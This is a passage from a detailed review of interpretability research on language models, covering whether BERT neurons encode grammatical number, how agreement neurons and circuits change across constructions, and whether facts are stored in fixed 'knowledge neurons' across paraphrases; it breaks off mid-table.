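### Words that allow both numbers

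The main evidence against a simple grammatical interpretation is that suppressing the plural neuron significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", which does not require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is correct English). The probabilities of "any", "all" and "unified" also shifted, though generally by less than those of words that strictly require one grammatical number.

"Single", "unique" and "sole" belong with these words. English adjectives do not agree with their nouns in number, so "single parents" and "unique features" are grammatical. A neuron that dealt only with determiner-noun agreement should therefore not affect adjectives. Niu and colleagues initially present the effect on these adjectives as a sign of how far it generalises, but it is a problem for the claim that the neuron handles agreement.

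The affected words all appear more often with one grammatical number than with the other. For example, "scattered" usually precedes plurals and "sole" usually precedes singulars. Niu and colleagues conclude that only "superficial cues such as word co-occurrence frequency" can fully account for the pattern. This explains why the neuron affects "scattered" at all, and why it affects the flexible words less than the strict ones.

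The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a neuron that carried only grammatical number would produce the same pattern. BERT is trained to predict words, and number helps it predict "scattered". Suppose half of all nouns are plural, but 90% of the nouns after "scattered" are. Knowing that the noun is plural then makes "scattered" 1.8 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.5). The factor is 2 for "several", which always precedes a plural, and 1 for "my" if it precedes singulars and plurals equally often. If suppressing the neuron removed all information about number, "several" would score −1, "scattered" −0.8 and "my" 0.

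The result for "scattered" shows that BERT uses the neuron's output statistically, but not whether the neuron tracks grammatical number, plural meaning or particular combinations of words.

### What the neuron might track

On the grammatical-number account, neuron 1094 signals that the noun is grammatically plural, and later layers use this signal for every word that depends on the noun's number. The best evidence is the range of determiners the neuron affects, especially "every", which takes a singular noun even though "every horse" refers to many horses. Niu and colleagues list "every" with the singular words to which the effect extends. Findings from other models make this account more plausible. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that activating one plural feature makes a model predict plural verbs in different languages. Kryvosheieva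 and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share some of their units. Neither result is about single MLP neurons, and according to the cross-language study, interventions on neurons often disturb unrelated concepts.

**Plural meaning.** The neuron might instead respond to the idea of more than one thing. This would explain the adjectives most naturally, since "scattered" describes things in several places and "sole" means there is only one. A phrase's meaning and grammar usually agree in number, but "the group" refers to several people and is grammatically singular.

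*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020) taught BERT and GPT-2 an invented noun, "wuz". The training sentences suggested that the noun was plural only through their meaning, as in "The wuz gathered quietly", where the verb would have the same form with a singular noun. After training, the models were better at choosing "themselves" for the new noun, but their choice between singular and plural verbs changed little. BERT can evidently learn something about plurality from meaning without applying it to every kind of agreement.

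Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural features also responded partly to meaning. One was strongest on words for people, such as "children" and "teachers", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". Neuron 1094 seems less selective, because the search found it for all the plural word pairs. The word "every" is the main difficulty for the meaning account, because it should behave more like a plural word if only meaning mattered.

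In the strong version of the co-occurrence explanation, BERT has learned which particular words go together, such as "scattered" with "showers", and the neuron reflects many such pairings rather than a general notion of number. The best evidence for this version is that the effect follows usage even where either a singular or a plural noun would be grammatical. But the search found neuron 1094 for every plural noun in the test, regardless of which words usually appear with that noun, and a list of pairings would probably give more uneven results.

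Studdiford and Misra show that models can go beyond such pairings. They taught two new nouns to two vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. One noun appeared with pictures of a single creature and the other with pictures of several. The captions were otherwise identical, so no neighbouring word showed whether the noun was singular or plural. Training changed only the vectors of the new words. Both models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with up to three other nouns between the new noun and the verb.

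Studdiford and Misra had also used ordinary nouns to work out how to intervene on the models' choice of verb. The same interventions generally worked on the new nouns, and worked equally well whether the models had learned a noun from pictures or from text. This is good evidence that a model can have a general representation of number, but it does not establish that neuron 1094 is part of one, because the experiment dealt with verbs and with much newer models than BERT.

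In the weak version of the co-occurrence account, the neuron encodes grammatical number, and BERT has learned from usage how strongly each modifier is associated with plurals. This version is hard to dispute, but it is compatible with the grammatical account and does not make the neuron's signal superficial.

**A shared output direction.** The three accounts above all concern what makes the neuron active. The words might also move together because of what the neuron writes. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) explains how a neuron affects the whole vocabulary at once. Each word w has an output vector, e_w, which the model compares with the residual stream to score that word. A neuron with activation m and writing weights v therefore multiplies the word's probability by a factor:

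factor = exp(m × (v · e_w))

The model then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In an invented example, m is 2 and v · e_w is 0.35 for "those", 0.30 for "several" and 0.10 for "scattered". The factors are about 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2. Suppressing the neuron removes these factors, which gives effects of about −1.0, −0.8 and −0.2 before rescaling. The neuron could affect all three words simply because their output vectors point in similar directions. If the neuron is active before a singular noun, it could affect them there too.

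Solinsky and Pakhomov found an output direction of this kind in Pythia-70m. It promotes "are", "have", "were" and "seem", along with the French "sont" and the Italian "hanno". They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it artificially, but Pythia did not normally use it for subject-verb agreement in the sentences they studied. We therefore can't reliably infer what a unit detects from the words it promotes.

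The formula is only an approximation for neuron 1094, because two more layers and a final transformation come between the neuron and BERT's output. The neuron may also be polysemantic. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a method for splitting such a neuron's weights into parts, each of which promotes its own set of words. Applying this method to neuron 1094 could show whether "several" and "scattered" depend on the same part.

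### Tests that would separate these explanations

Three prompts would do much to distinguish between the accounts. The table gives the expected change in the probability of "these" when a researcher suppresses neuron 1094.

| Explanation | "Carl buys ___ scissors", meaning one pair | A new noun that BERT has seen only with plural verbs | "Carl cures ___ horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number | Falls | Falls | Little change |
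| Plural meaning | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Co-occurrence of particular words | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Shared output direction alone | Falls | Falls | Falls |

"Scissors" separates grammar from meaning because it is grammatically plural even when it refers to one object. The rest of the prompt would have to make clear that Carl is buying a single pair, since "scissors" can also refer to several. *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022) discusses such nouns, including "trousers", and also "rice", which provides the opposite test because it refers to many grains but is not grammatically plural.

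A researcher could test the strong version of the co-occurrence account by adding an invented noun to BERT's vocabulary as a single token, so that no final "s" marks it as plural. The researcher would train only that word's vector, using sentences like "The ___ are tired", and would never place the word after "these", "several" or any other modifier that indicates number. If suppressing neuron 1094 still made BERT less likely to predict "these" before this noun, memorized pairings of modifiers and nouns could not explain the effect.

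A shared output direction is enough to explain the effect if "these" falls by the same ratio before the singular "horse" as before "horses". If "these" falls only before "horses", one of the other accounts is needed to explain what activates the neuron. Comparing the products v · e_w with the measured effects across all 24 modifiers would show how much of the pattern the output vectors explain.

Testing different modifiers would help separate meaning from usage. "Prying" appears mostly in "prying eyes", but its meaning does not imply more than one, and "a prying neighbour" is normal English. If suppressing the neuron lowers the probability of "prying" before plural nouns in general, usage matters independently of meaning. If suppression also lowers the probability of a modifier that implies several things but appears equally often with singular and plural nouns, usage cannot explain that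 drop. Each test word would have to be a single token in BERT's vocabulary, and its frequencies should come from text like BERT's training data, English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

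## When the grammatical construction changes

In the searches described so far, BERT always predicted a determiner, but English marks number elsewhere too. Nouns have plural forms, verbs agree with their subjects ("the horse eats", "the horses eat"), and reflexive pronouns agree with the words they refer to ("herself", "themselves"). Niu and colleagues ran the search on 16 BLiMP paradigms that cover all of these, and their appendix lists the neurons it found in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

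They chose these neurons partly by hand, as before. The lists give no frequencies outside the original paradigm, so readers can't tell a neuron that recurred in nearly every prompt from one that barely qualified.

### The same blank in a different noun phrase

Four of the paradigms blank out the determiner. They differ in whether the noun is irregular and whether an adjective comes before it. In all four, neuron 1094 in layer 9 is the only plural neuron on BERT's list, and neuron 2096 in layer 10 is the only singular one.

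Some of these sentences are harder than "Carl cures ___ horses". In "That adult has brought ___ purple octopus", the word after the blank is an adjective, and the noun ends in "s" although it is singular. The attribution patterns were about as similar to each other in the harder sets as in the original one, with R² between 0.55 and 0.58 in every set. The finding therefore holds under these changes, but the changes are small: the blank still comes at the start of the same noun phrase, and BERT still chooses among the same four words.

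### When BERT has to supply the noun

Four other paradigms test the same rule with the blank in a different place. In "Craig explored that ___", BERT has to rank "grocery store" above "grocery stores". The list for each of these paradigms has roughly 20 to 35 neurons, and none includes neuron 1094 or 2096.

The search seems to have worked at least as well here as when BERT predicted the determiner. At the original 70% sharing threshold, an average of 3.9 to 9.8 neurons passed, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 for the determiner. R² was also as high or higher, at 0.56 to 0.67. So prompts with the same pair of words did share neurons, but different pairs seem to have had different neurons.

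Niu and colleagues leave explaining why the number of neurons varies to future work. It probably varies because the score measures the probability of one particular word, and the determiner paradigms have only four right answers while the noun paradigms have many. A neuron that promotes "horses" and no other noun would score well whenever "horses" is the answer, so each noun could add a few such neurons to the list.

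Some neurons do recur. Neurons 698 and 2158 in layer 9, 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11 are on all four plural lists, including those for irregular nouns like "mice". Two of them, 1178 and 2995, turn up again when BERT has to predict a plural subject from its verb, which is a different grammatical rule:

| What BERT predicts | Example | Singular neurons | Plural neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "Carl cures ___ horses" | 2096 (layer 10) | 1094 (layer 9) |
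| Noun after a determiner | "Craig explored that ___" | Dozens | Dozens, including 1178 (layer 10) and 2995 (layer 11) |
| Noun before its verb | "The ___ crumples" | 1350 (layer 11) | 1178 (layer 10), 2995 (layer 11) |
| Verb | "Jeffrey ___ criticized Donald" | 455 (layer 10), 153 and 1541 (layer 11) | 1073 and 1307 (layer 11) |
| Reflexive pronoun | "Many teenagers were helping ___" | 1712 (layer 9) | 2070 (layer 11) |

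Which neurons matter depends more on the kind of word BERT has to produce than on the grammatical rule. When the blank moves from the determiner to the noun, the whole set of neurons changes, even though the rule stays the same. Neurons 1178 and 2995 remain when the rule changes, because the answer is still a plural noun. Neuron 1712 also fits this pattern. It is on the lists for both singular reflexive pronouns and feminine pronouns, so it may simply promote "herself".

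This supports the idea that neuron 1094 affects many modifiers partly because their output vectors point in similar directions. It doesn't rule out a more general number signal elsewhere in BERT, for example at the noun's position, which the search did not cover.

### Verbs with another noun in the way

Two of the subject-verb paradigms add a distractor, a noun that could mislead the model about whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the noun nearest the verb is plural, but the verb has to be singular. In "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", a relative clause containing the singular noun "Natalie" separates the plural subject from its verb.

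BERT's plural neurons change gradually across these sentences. Without a distractor, they are neurons 1073 and 1307 in layer 11. With a phrase like "of lights", 1307 stays and neuron 2253 in layer 9 replaces 1073. With a relative clause, only 2253 remains. The singular neuron 1541 in layer 11 is on all four verb lists.

GPT-2's lists contain the same five neurons for singular verbs and the same ten for plural verbs, with or without a distractor. At face value, this is the best evidence in the appendix that individual neurons keep their role when the construction changes. But the match is suspicious, because the lists for BERT and LLaMA-2 vary, and four separate searches would be unlikely to return exactly the same 15 neurons. Niu and colleagues may have selected the neurons on one paradigm and reused the list for the others.

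Some of LLaMA-2's results raise a similar question. Its neurons for predicting a noun are identical with and without an adjective, and all three localisation measures match to two decimal places. The sentences are different, so the tables may include one set of results twice. Someone should rerun these searches before relying on GPT-2's constancy.

In each of the four paradigms, neuron 566 in layer 31 is the only LLaMA-2 neuron identified for singular verbs. The neurons identified for plural verbs vary by paradigm, but always include neuron 5279 in layer 30. That neuron is also identified for singular nouns, so neither "plural neuron" nor "singular neuron" describes it.

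Neuron 5279 may promote forms without "-s", though this is an inference from the lists. English adds "-s" to plural nouns and singular verbs, so the singular noun "horse" and the plural verb "eat" both lack it. This would also explain why the neuron appears for singular pronouns ("himself" rather than "themselves") but not for irregular singular nouns such as "mouse", whose plural often has no "-s" either. At least one result doesn't fit this reading, because the neuron is on the list for masculine pronouns but not for feminine ones, even though "himself" and "herself" both lack the ending.

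Alternatively, the neuron may push in opposite directions for nouns and verbs, as neurons in LLaMA models can. A prompt such as "I ___ bread every day" would help test the first reading, because "I" is singular but takes "eat". If suppressing neuron 5279 makes "eat" less likely there too, the neuron does not track plural subjects.

### Units that respond to a broken rule

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much more sharing between constructions. They tested seven left-to-right language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP paradigm, they selected the 1% of residual stream units that best separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They measured each unit at the last token of the sentence, ignored whether its activation was positive or negative, and compared the difference between the two groups of sentences with the variation within each group.

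To check that the result does not depend on particular sentences, they split each paradigm into two halves of 500 pairs and searched each half separately. The two sets of units they found shared between 63% and 95% of their members, depending on the paradigm, compared with an expected 1% for random sets. This overlap is a useful benchmark, because two constructions are unlikely to share more units than two halves of the same construction.

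| Sets of units | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same paradigm | 63% to 95% |
| Determiner-noun agreement, varying the noun or varying the determiner | 86% |
| Pairs of determiner-noun paradigms, on average | 69% |
| Pairs of subject-verb paradigms, on average | 40% |
| Pairs of reflexive-pronoun paradigms, on average | 23% |
| Different types of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Agreement and a change of meaning only | 13% |
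| Agreement and other kinds of grammar | 6% to 8% |
| Grammatical sentences with random labels | 1% |

The 86% is close to the most one could expect. It is for the same contrast in which BERT had no listed number neurons in common.

For the random labels in the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labeled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the search. The overlap of 1.03% shows that the method doesn't keep returning the same units just because their activations are unusually large or variable. But the units it finds could still be responding to some other consistent difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For instance, "that horses" is rare as well as ungrammatical, so units could be responding to its rarity.

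To control for this kind of problem, the researchers changed the meaning of sentences by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency. They checked a sample by hand to confirm that the grammar was still correct. The resulting units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax, but 13% is not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different types of agreement, and it is higher than the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Some of the overlap between agreement types could therefore come from units that respond to any unexpected word. The comparison is rough because the control sentences came from a mix of many paradigms.

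Two models account for most of the accuracy lost when the researchers set the selected units to zero. Gemma lost 20.91 percentage points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five lost 3.9 on average. The advantage over random units also depends on how the researchers intervene:

| Intervention | Loss with selected units | Loss with random units |
|---|---|---|
| Set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
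| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Set 1% of units to an average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The average in the last row is a single number calculated over all the units in the model, so it is not a normal value for many units. That may be why replacing random units did so much damage.

A more important limit for generalisation is that the researchers only tested the removal of a paradigm's units on other sentences from that paradigm. They did not remove the subject-verb units and test determiner-noun agreement, so their results don't show whether the shared units have the same function in both. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, criticise the study more broadly for not verifying that its units directly affect behaviour. That is too harsh, because removing the units did reduce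 accuracy, but it is fair as a criticism of the claim about sharing.

### Why both results can be right

The neurons identified in BERT changed completely when the blank moved from the determiner to the noun, while 86% of the units identified in the seven newer models remained the same across what looks like the same change. The two studies measured different things, so these results do not contradict each other.

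The most important difference between the studies is where they measured. Niu and colleagues scored BERT's neurons at the blank, while it was predicting a word. Predicting "those" is a different task from predicting "horses". Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activations at the end of a complete sentence, normally the full stop in BLiMP. By then the model isn't predicting either word. A mismatch such as "that horses" looks the same whether the researcher changed the determiner or the noun, so the two paradigms contain much the same errors, and one would expect a high overlap.

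Whether two constructions appear to share a unit also depends on the kind of unit studied. A residual stream unit is a running total to which many neurons contribute. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to entry 300 in sentences about determiners, and a different neuron adds 2 to the same entry in sentences about verbs. A search of the residual stream would find a shared unit even though the two constructions use different neurons. Kumon and Yanaka raise this problem with earlier work on the residual stream, where similar contents may come from different attention heads or MLP blocks.

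The sets also differ greatly in size. Each GPT2-XL set has 768 units, while the BERT search would have kept only the top few for each pair of words. Two sets of 768 units can share 86% of their members and still have different units at the top.

Finally, the two searches select for different behaviour. The BERT search selects for neurons that raise the probability of the right word. The residual stream search selects for units whose activation differs between good and bad sentences, even if the model never uses them to choose a word. Only the second search would find a unit that responds to an error only after it has appeared.

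Running both searches on the same model would show how much each difference contributes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did part of this by also searching the outputs of the attention and MLP components. Agreement relied mostly on MLP outputs, which fits the BERT study's choice of MLP neurons. But these outputs are sums over thousands of neurons, so they cannot show whether two constructions use the same neurons.

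### Sharing outside agreement

Whether constructions use the same parts of the model also depends on the grammatical phenomenon. Kumon and Yanaka compared two phenomena using activation patching, in which researchers copy one component's activation from a slightly different sentence and observe how the prediction changes.

The first was the filler-gap dependency, in which a word like "who" stands for something missing later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". The same few attention heads in Pythia 1B, notably two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried the information across seven such constructions, including questions and relative clauses.

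Kumon and Yanaka also tested words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. A sentence can start with "No student liked any", but "The student liked any" is odd. The eight constructions in this group had no common mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words depend on both meaning and structure, in a combination that varies between constructions.

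Even the positive result provides little evidence about single neurons, because the study patched whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Each MLP block in Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, so two constructions could rely on the same block without sharing any important neurons.

### When something separates the subject from its verb

The idea that a unit might matter in one construction but not in another predates the work on BERT. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, an earlier type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether the network still chose the right verb form.

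Two units had a large effect on verb agreement, 776 for plural subjects and 988 for singular ones. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" from 92% to 48%, about the same as guessing. Removing unit 988 reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" from 87.2% to 54.2%. But removing either unit reduced accuracy by less than 10% on simple sentences like "The boys greet" and on sentences with a single adverb before the verb. The network had other, more distributed ways to handle those. A researcher would have missed both units by testing only simple sentences, and might have concluded that they handle all agreement by testing only the harder ones.

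*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar division in GPT-2. The researchers changed individual units to the values they would have had if a singular subject had been plural, or the reverse, and looked at the 5% with the strongest effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effects kept growing towards the last layer. When even one word separated the two, the effects peaked in the first layer and the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the last layer. Similar structures also shared more of their top units, although the published comparison uses the layer that best matched the expected similarities.

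Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms, but some of the difference may come from where they intervened. If they changed units only at the subject's position, a change in the last layer could affect the verb only when the subject was the last word of the prompt. Otherwise the effect would be zero, because no later layer could move the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. This would also explain why the effect approached zero in the last layer for every structure in XLNet, which predicts each word from a separate position.

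Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, reduced much of subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B to a circuit (a set of connected model parts) of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons work at the subject's position. They are strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and other words. The head then moves information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, three neurons promote the right verb form and five work against it.

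The researchers found the circuit using sentences like "The guard near the doctors". To test it elsewhere, they measured its sufficiency, which is how far the circuit alone can switch the model's choice of verb. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms and called it the gap, G:

sufficiency = (G before − G after the swap) / (G before − G for the opposite sentence)

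The swap replaces only the circuit's activations with those from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. It moved the gap in the original sentences from 3.48 to −2.29, a change of 5.77. The gap in the opposite sentences was −3.48, so changing the whole subject would move it by 6.96. The swap therefore produced 83% of the full change.

| Beginning of the sentence | Sufficiency |
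|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (original) | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 80% |
| "The guard" | 78% |
| "Apparently, the guard near the doctors" | 81% |
| "The guard near the respected senior doctors" | 88% |
| "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

The circuit works about as well with relative clauses as in the original sentences. It also works with 13 new subjects (82%) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). For such a small circuit, this is strong evidence that it generalises across constructions.

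The exception is an adverb before the verb. The gap was still 0.56 after the swap, so on average the model still scored the original verb form higher. Distance cannot be the reason, because two extra adjectives had no such effect. The adverb does not impair agreement either, since the gap before the swap was 3.70, slightly larger than usual. The model evidently still gets agreement right but relies more on parts outside the circuit.

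Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons that act on the verb may work only directly after a noun phrase. The neurons that detect plural subjects could still do so, with different neurons using that information after an adverb. They propose testing this by keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching for new neurons at the adverb's position.

The circuit also transferred unevenly between constructions. Activations from the longer sentences controlled the verb in "The guard" with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%, but activations from "The guard" reached only 53% to 59% in the longer sentences. In the short prompt, the subject is also the last word, so the model detects the plural and predicts the verb at the same position. A test that transfers activations in only one direction could make two constructions look almost interchangeable or only loosely related, depending on the direction.

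## Facts whose neurons change when the question is rephrased

If the knowledge neuron thesis is right, rewording a question should not change its neurons. Chen and colleagues tested this on 27,610 ParaRel facts from 36 relations, using three left-to-right models (GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b). They searched separately for the neurons for each wording of a fact, then counted how many neurons the wordings shared. In effect, they measured how much the original search by Dai and colleagues discards by keeping only shared neurons.

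### Two consistency scores

They defined a strict score and a relaxed one:

strict score = neurons found for every wording / all neurons found

relaxed score = neurons found for more than one wording / all neurons found

Suppose a fact has three wordings, and the searches return neurons A, B and C for the first, A, B and D for the second, and A, E and F for the third. Only one of the six different neurons, A, appears every time, so the strict score is 1/6, or 0.17. A and B both appear more than once, so the relaxed score is 2/6, or 0.33. With only two wordings, both scores equal the Jaccard index, a common measure of how much two sets overlap.

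Chen and colleagues used the relaxed score so that missing one neuron would affect the result less, and called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with the original search method and two later variants.

| Model | Original method | Sequential variant | Multilingual variant | Inconsistent under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
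| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

On LLaMA3-8b, even the facts labeled consistent had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19, so more than 80% of their neurons turned up for just one wording. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03.

The increase from GPT-2 to LLaMA3-8b depends partly on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues also tried Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates the scores into two groups. The share of facts that all three methods called inconsistent was then 53% for GPT-2 and 70% for both LLaMA models. They also report very strong statistical differences between the consistent and inconsistent facts, but these mean little because they compared the groups on the same score they used to form them.

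### More wordings, lower scores

Both scores tend to fall as the number of wordings grows, even if any two wordings overlap as much as before. If every wording of a fact returns four neurons, two shared by all wordings and two unique to that one, then three wordings give eight different neurons and a score of 0.25. Nine wordings give 20 different neurons and a score of 0.10, right at the cut-off. ParaRel usually has about nine wordings per fact, so a fact could be a borderline case even when half of the neurons from each wording are shared by all the others.

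By the same arithmetic, a fact with nine wordings would get the average score of 0.03 if about a fifth of each wording's neurons were common to all nine. That is still little sharing and a real problem for the thesis, but it is much less extreme than 0.03 sounds.

Comparing wordings two at a time avoids the problem. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts four times each, then made this comparison in GPT-J, a left-to-right model. The original search found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt. The paper gives the overlap between wordings as 37.3% in one place and 27.5% in another. In the invented example, any two wordings share two neurons out of six, or 33%, so both figures could come from facts that Chen and colleagues would call borderline.

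This is the closest thing to a replication. It uses a different model and newly written paraphrases, but it is not fully independent because Kang Liu and Jun Zhao co-wrote both papers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that individual facts cannot be localised. The overlap they report is low for a method meant to find where a fact is stored, but it is far higher than chance, because GPT-J has hundreds of thousands of neurons and two random sets of 15 would almost never share one.

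The overlap between two wordings of a fact should probably be compared with the overlap between prompts about different facts, rather than with chance, because some neurons get high scores whatever the fact. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the original method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons each appeared among the top 20 neurons for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. If neurons like these are common, two wordings of one fact could share high-scoring neurons without sharing any that are specific to that fact.

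### Erasing the neurons found for one wording

Counting shared neurons does not show whether the differences matter to the model's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore erased the neurons they had found for one wording by setting the corresponding MLP weights to zero, then asked the same question in other words. They also tried erasing the union, meaning every neuron found for any wording of the fact. These are the results for LLaMA3-8b:

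| Facts and neurons erased | Same wording now wrong | Other wordings now wrong | Unrelated answers changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, one wording | 28% | 30% | 17% | 4% |
| Inconsistent, one wording | 34% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Consistent, union | 30% | 35% | 20% | 18% |
| Inconsistent, union | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise of 105% means it more than doubled.)

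For consistent facts, erasing the neurons worked about as well on other wordings as on the one used to find them. For inconsistent facts, it had almost no effect on other wordings. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b showed the same pattern. The figures for other wordings were 47% for consistent facts and 9% for inconsistent ones in GPT-2, and 34% and 11% in LLaMA2-7b. This is the best evidence in the study, because Chen and colleagues had sorted the facts by overlap alone and the edits could have turned out differently. The neurons for inconsistent facts also did not differ merely because some of the model's answers were wrong, since LLaMA3-8b could still answer 96% of the other wordings correctly after the edit.

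But when the neurons for one wording of a question were erased, LLaMA3-8b still answered that wording correctly about two-thirds of the time.

The union results are harder to interpret. Erasing the union removes the neurons found for each wording, so query-specific neurons would explain why 40% of the other wordings fail. However, the same edit changed 50% of the answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that it damaged the whole model. Inconsistent facts have larger unions almost by definition, and erasing more neurons does more harm wherever they are. Erasing the same number of neurons found for another fact would show how much of the 40% is specific to this fact's neurons.

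Chen and colleagues also tried replacing answers instead of erasing them. They subtracted a multiple of the old answer's word vector from each neuron's writing weights and added the same multiple of the new answer's. On LLaMA3-8b, the score for carrying the change over to other wordings was 0.29 for consistent facts and 0.08 for inconsistent ones. A neuron edited this way will promote the new answer on any prompt that activates it, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the old answer. These edits therefore test whether a neuron is active for several wordings, but provide little evidence about where the fact was stored.

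Other work also suggests caution about inferring where a model stores information from where edits succeed. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact by editing weights far from where existing methods had located it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, trained edits to make a model as truthful as possible. Editing 16 randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as editing the 16 heads chosen by localisation, and both worked about as well as retraining across the whole model.

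These results are evidence against inferring that a fact is stored in a particular place because an edit there worked. The argument from inconsistent facts is different because it relies on a crude edit that works for one wording and fails for others. Location also matters for side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing selected MLP neurons disturbed other knowledge less than using causal tracing to choose where to edit.

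### Query localization

Chen and colleagues propose replacing the thesis with "query localization". In this view, neurons are tied to a query, meaning one particular wording, rather than to the fact, and attention determines which neurons activate when the model receives that query.

To support the first part, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons and measured how the probability of the answer changed. The query's own neurons had a large effect. For inconsistent facts, neurons from the other wordings had a much smaller effect, especially those shared by all the other wordings. This last result is almost guaranteed, because inconsistent facts have few or no such neurons.

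For the second part, Chen and colleagues reduced the attention scores at heavily attended positions. The query's own neurons became less active, while neurons for other wordings and random neurons barely changed. The researchers take this as evidence of selection. But neurons for other wordings are already mostly inactive, so their activation can't fall much. An MLP neuron at the end of "The capital of Flanders is" also depends on attention for any information about Flanders, so blocking that information would reduce its activation under almost any theory.

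A stronger test would insert the attention output from one wording into the model's run on another. If attention selects the neurons, the first wording's neurons should then activate.

### Could the search simply be noisy?

Alternatively, every fact may have fixed neurons that the search is bad at finding. The search's errors would come from its cut-off score rather than from random variation, since the same prompt produces the same scores every time. A neuron could score just above the cut-off for one wording and just below it for the next, while doing almost the same job in both.

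The erasure results are evidence against this. If the neurons contributed about equally to all wordings, erasing them should have damaged the other wordings too, and for inconsistent facts it did not. The gap between 34% and 4% probably exaggerates the difference, because an answer changes only when erasure weakens it enough for another word to rank first. Erasing a neuron that contributed half as much to the other wordings might rarely change their answers.

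Chen and colleagues also point to the agreement between their three search methods. The methods agreed on 77% of facts on LLaMA3-8b, but each classified over 80% of facts as inconsistent, so three unrelated methods would have agreed on about 59% by chance. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that the methods pick out many of the same facts, because the three agreed on 42%, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

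However, all three methods are versions of integrated gradients and differ mainly in their starting point. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on starting from zero, but they could share any error that comes from relying on gradients. They might also agree because relations with more wordings tend to get lower scores under every method. A better test of the search would be whether the methods find the same neurons for a fact, not just whether they agree that the fact is inconsistent.

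Causal tracing is a more distinct method. It corrupts the subject of a prompt, restores the original activations one place at a time, and looks for the place that does most to bring the answer back. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tried it on differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT2-XL:

| Prompt, with "Paris" as the answer | Layer found |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
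| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Two wordings of a prompt about Seattle's Space Needle gave different layers, 18 and 14. These are only a few case studies, but Huang and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale: the top three layers for different wordings overlapped by about a third. Sensitivity to wording is evidently not limited to integrated gradients.

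### Searching with several wordings at once

If single-wording searches are unreliable, researchers can combine the scores from several wordings before choosing neurons. Chen and colleagues did this by taking each neuron's average score across wordings and subtracting a penalty for variation:

combined score = 0.7 × mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) does something comparable for features instead of neurons. It drops features that move in opposite directions for different wordings, then calculates two kinds of average. "Breadth" favours features that recur, and "peak" favours those that are strong for at least one wording. For two invented neurons with the same mean, the formulas give:

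| | Neuron A: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Neuron B: 4, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
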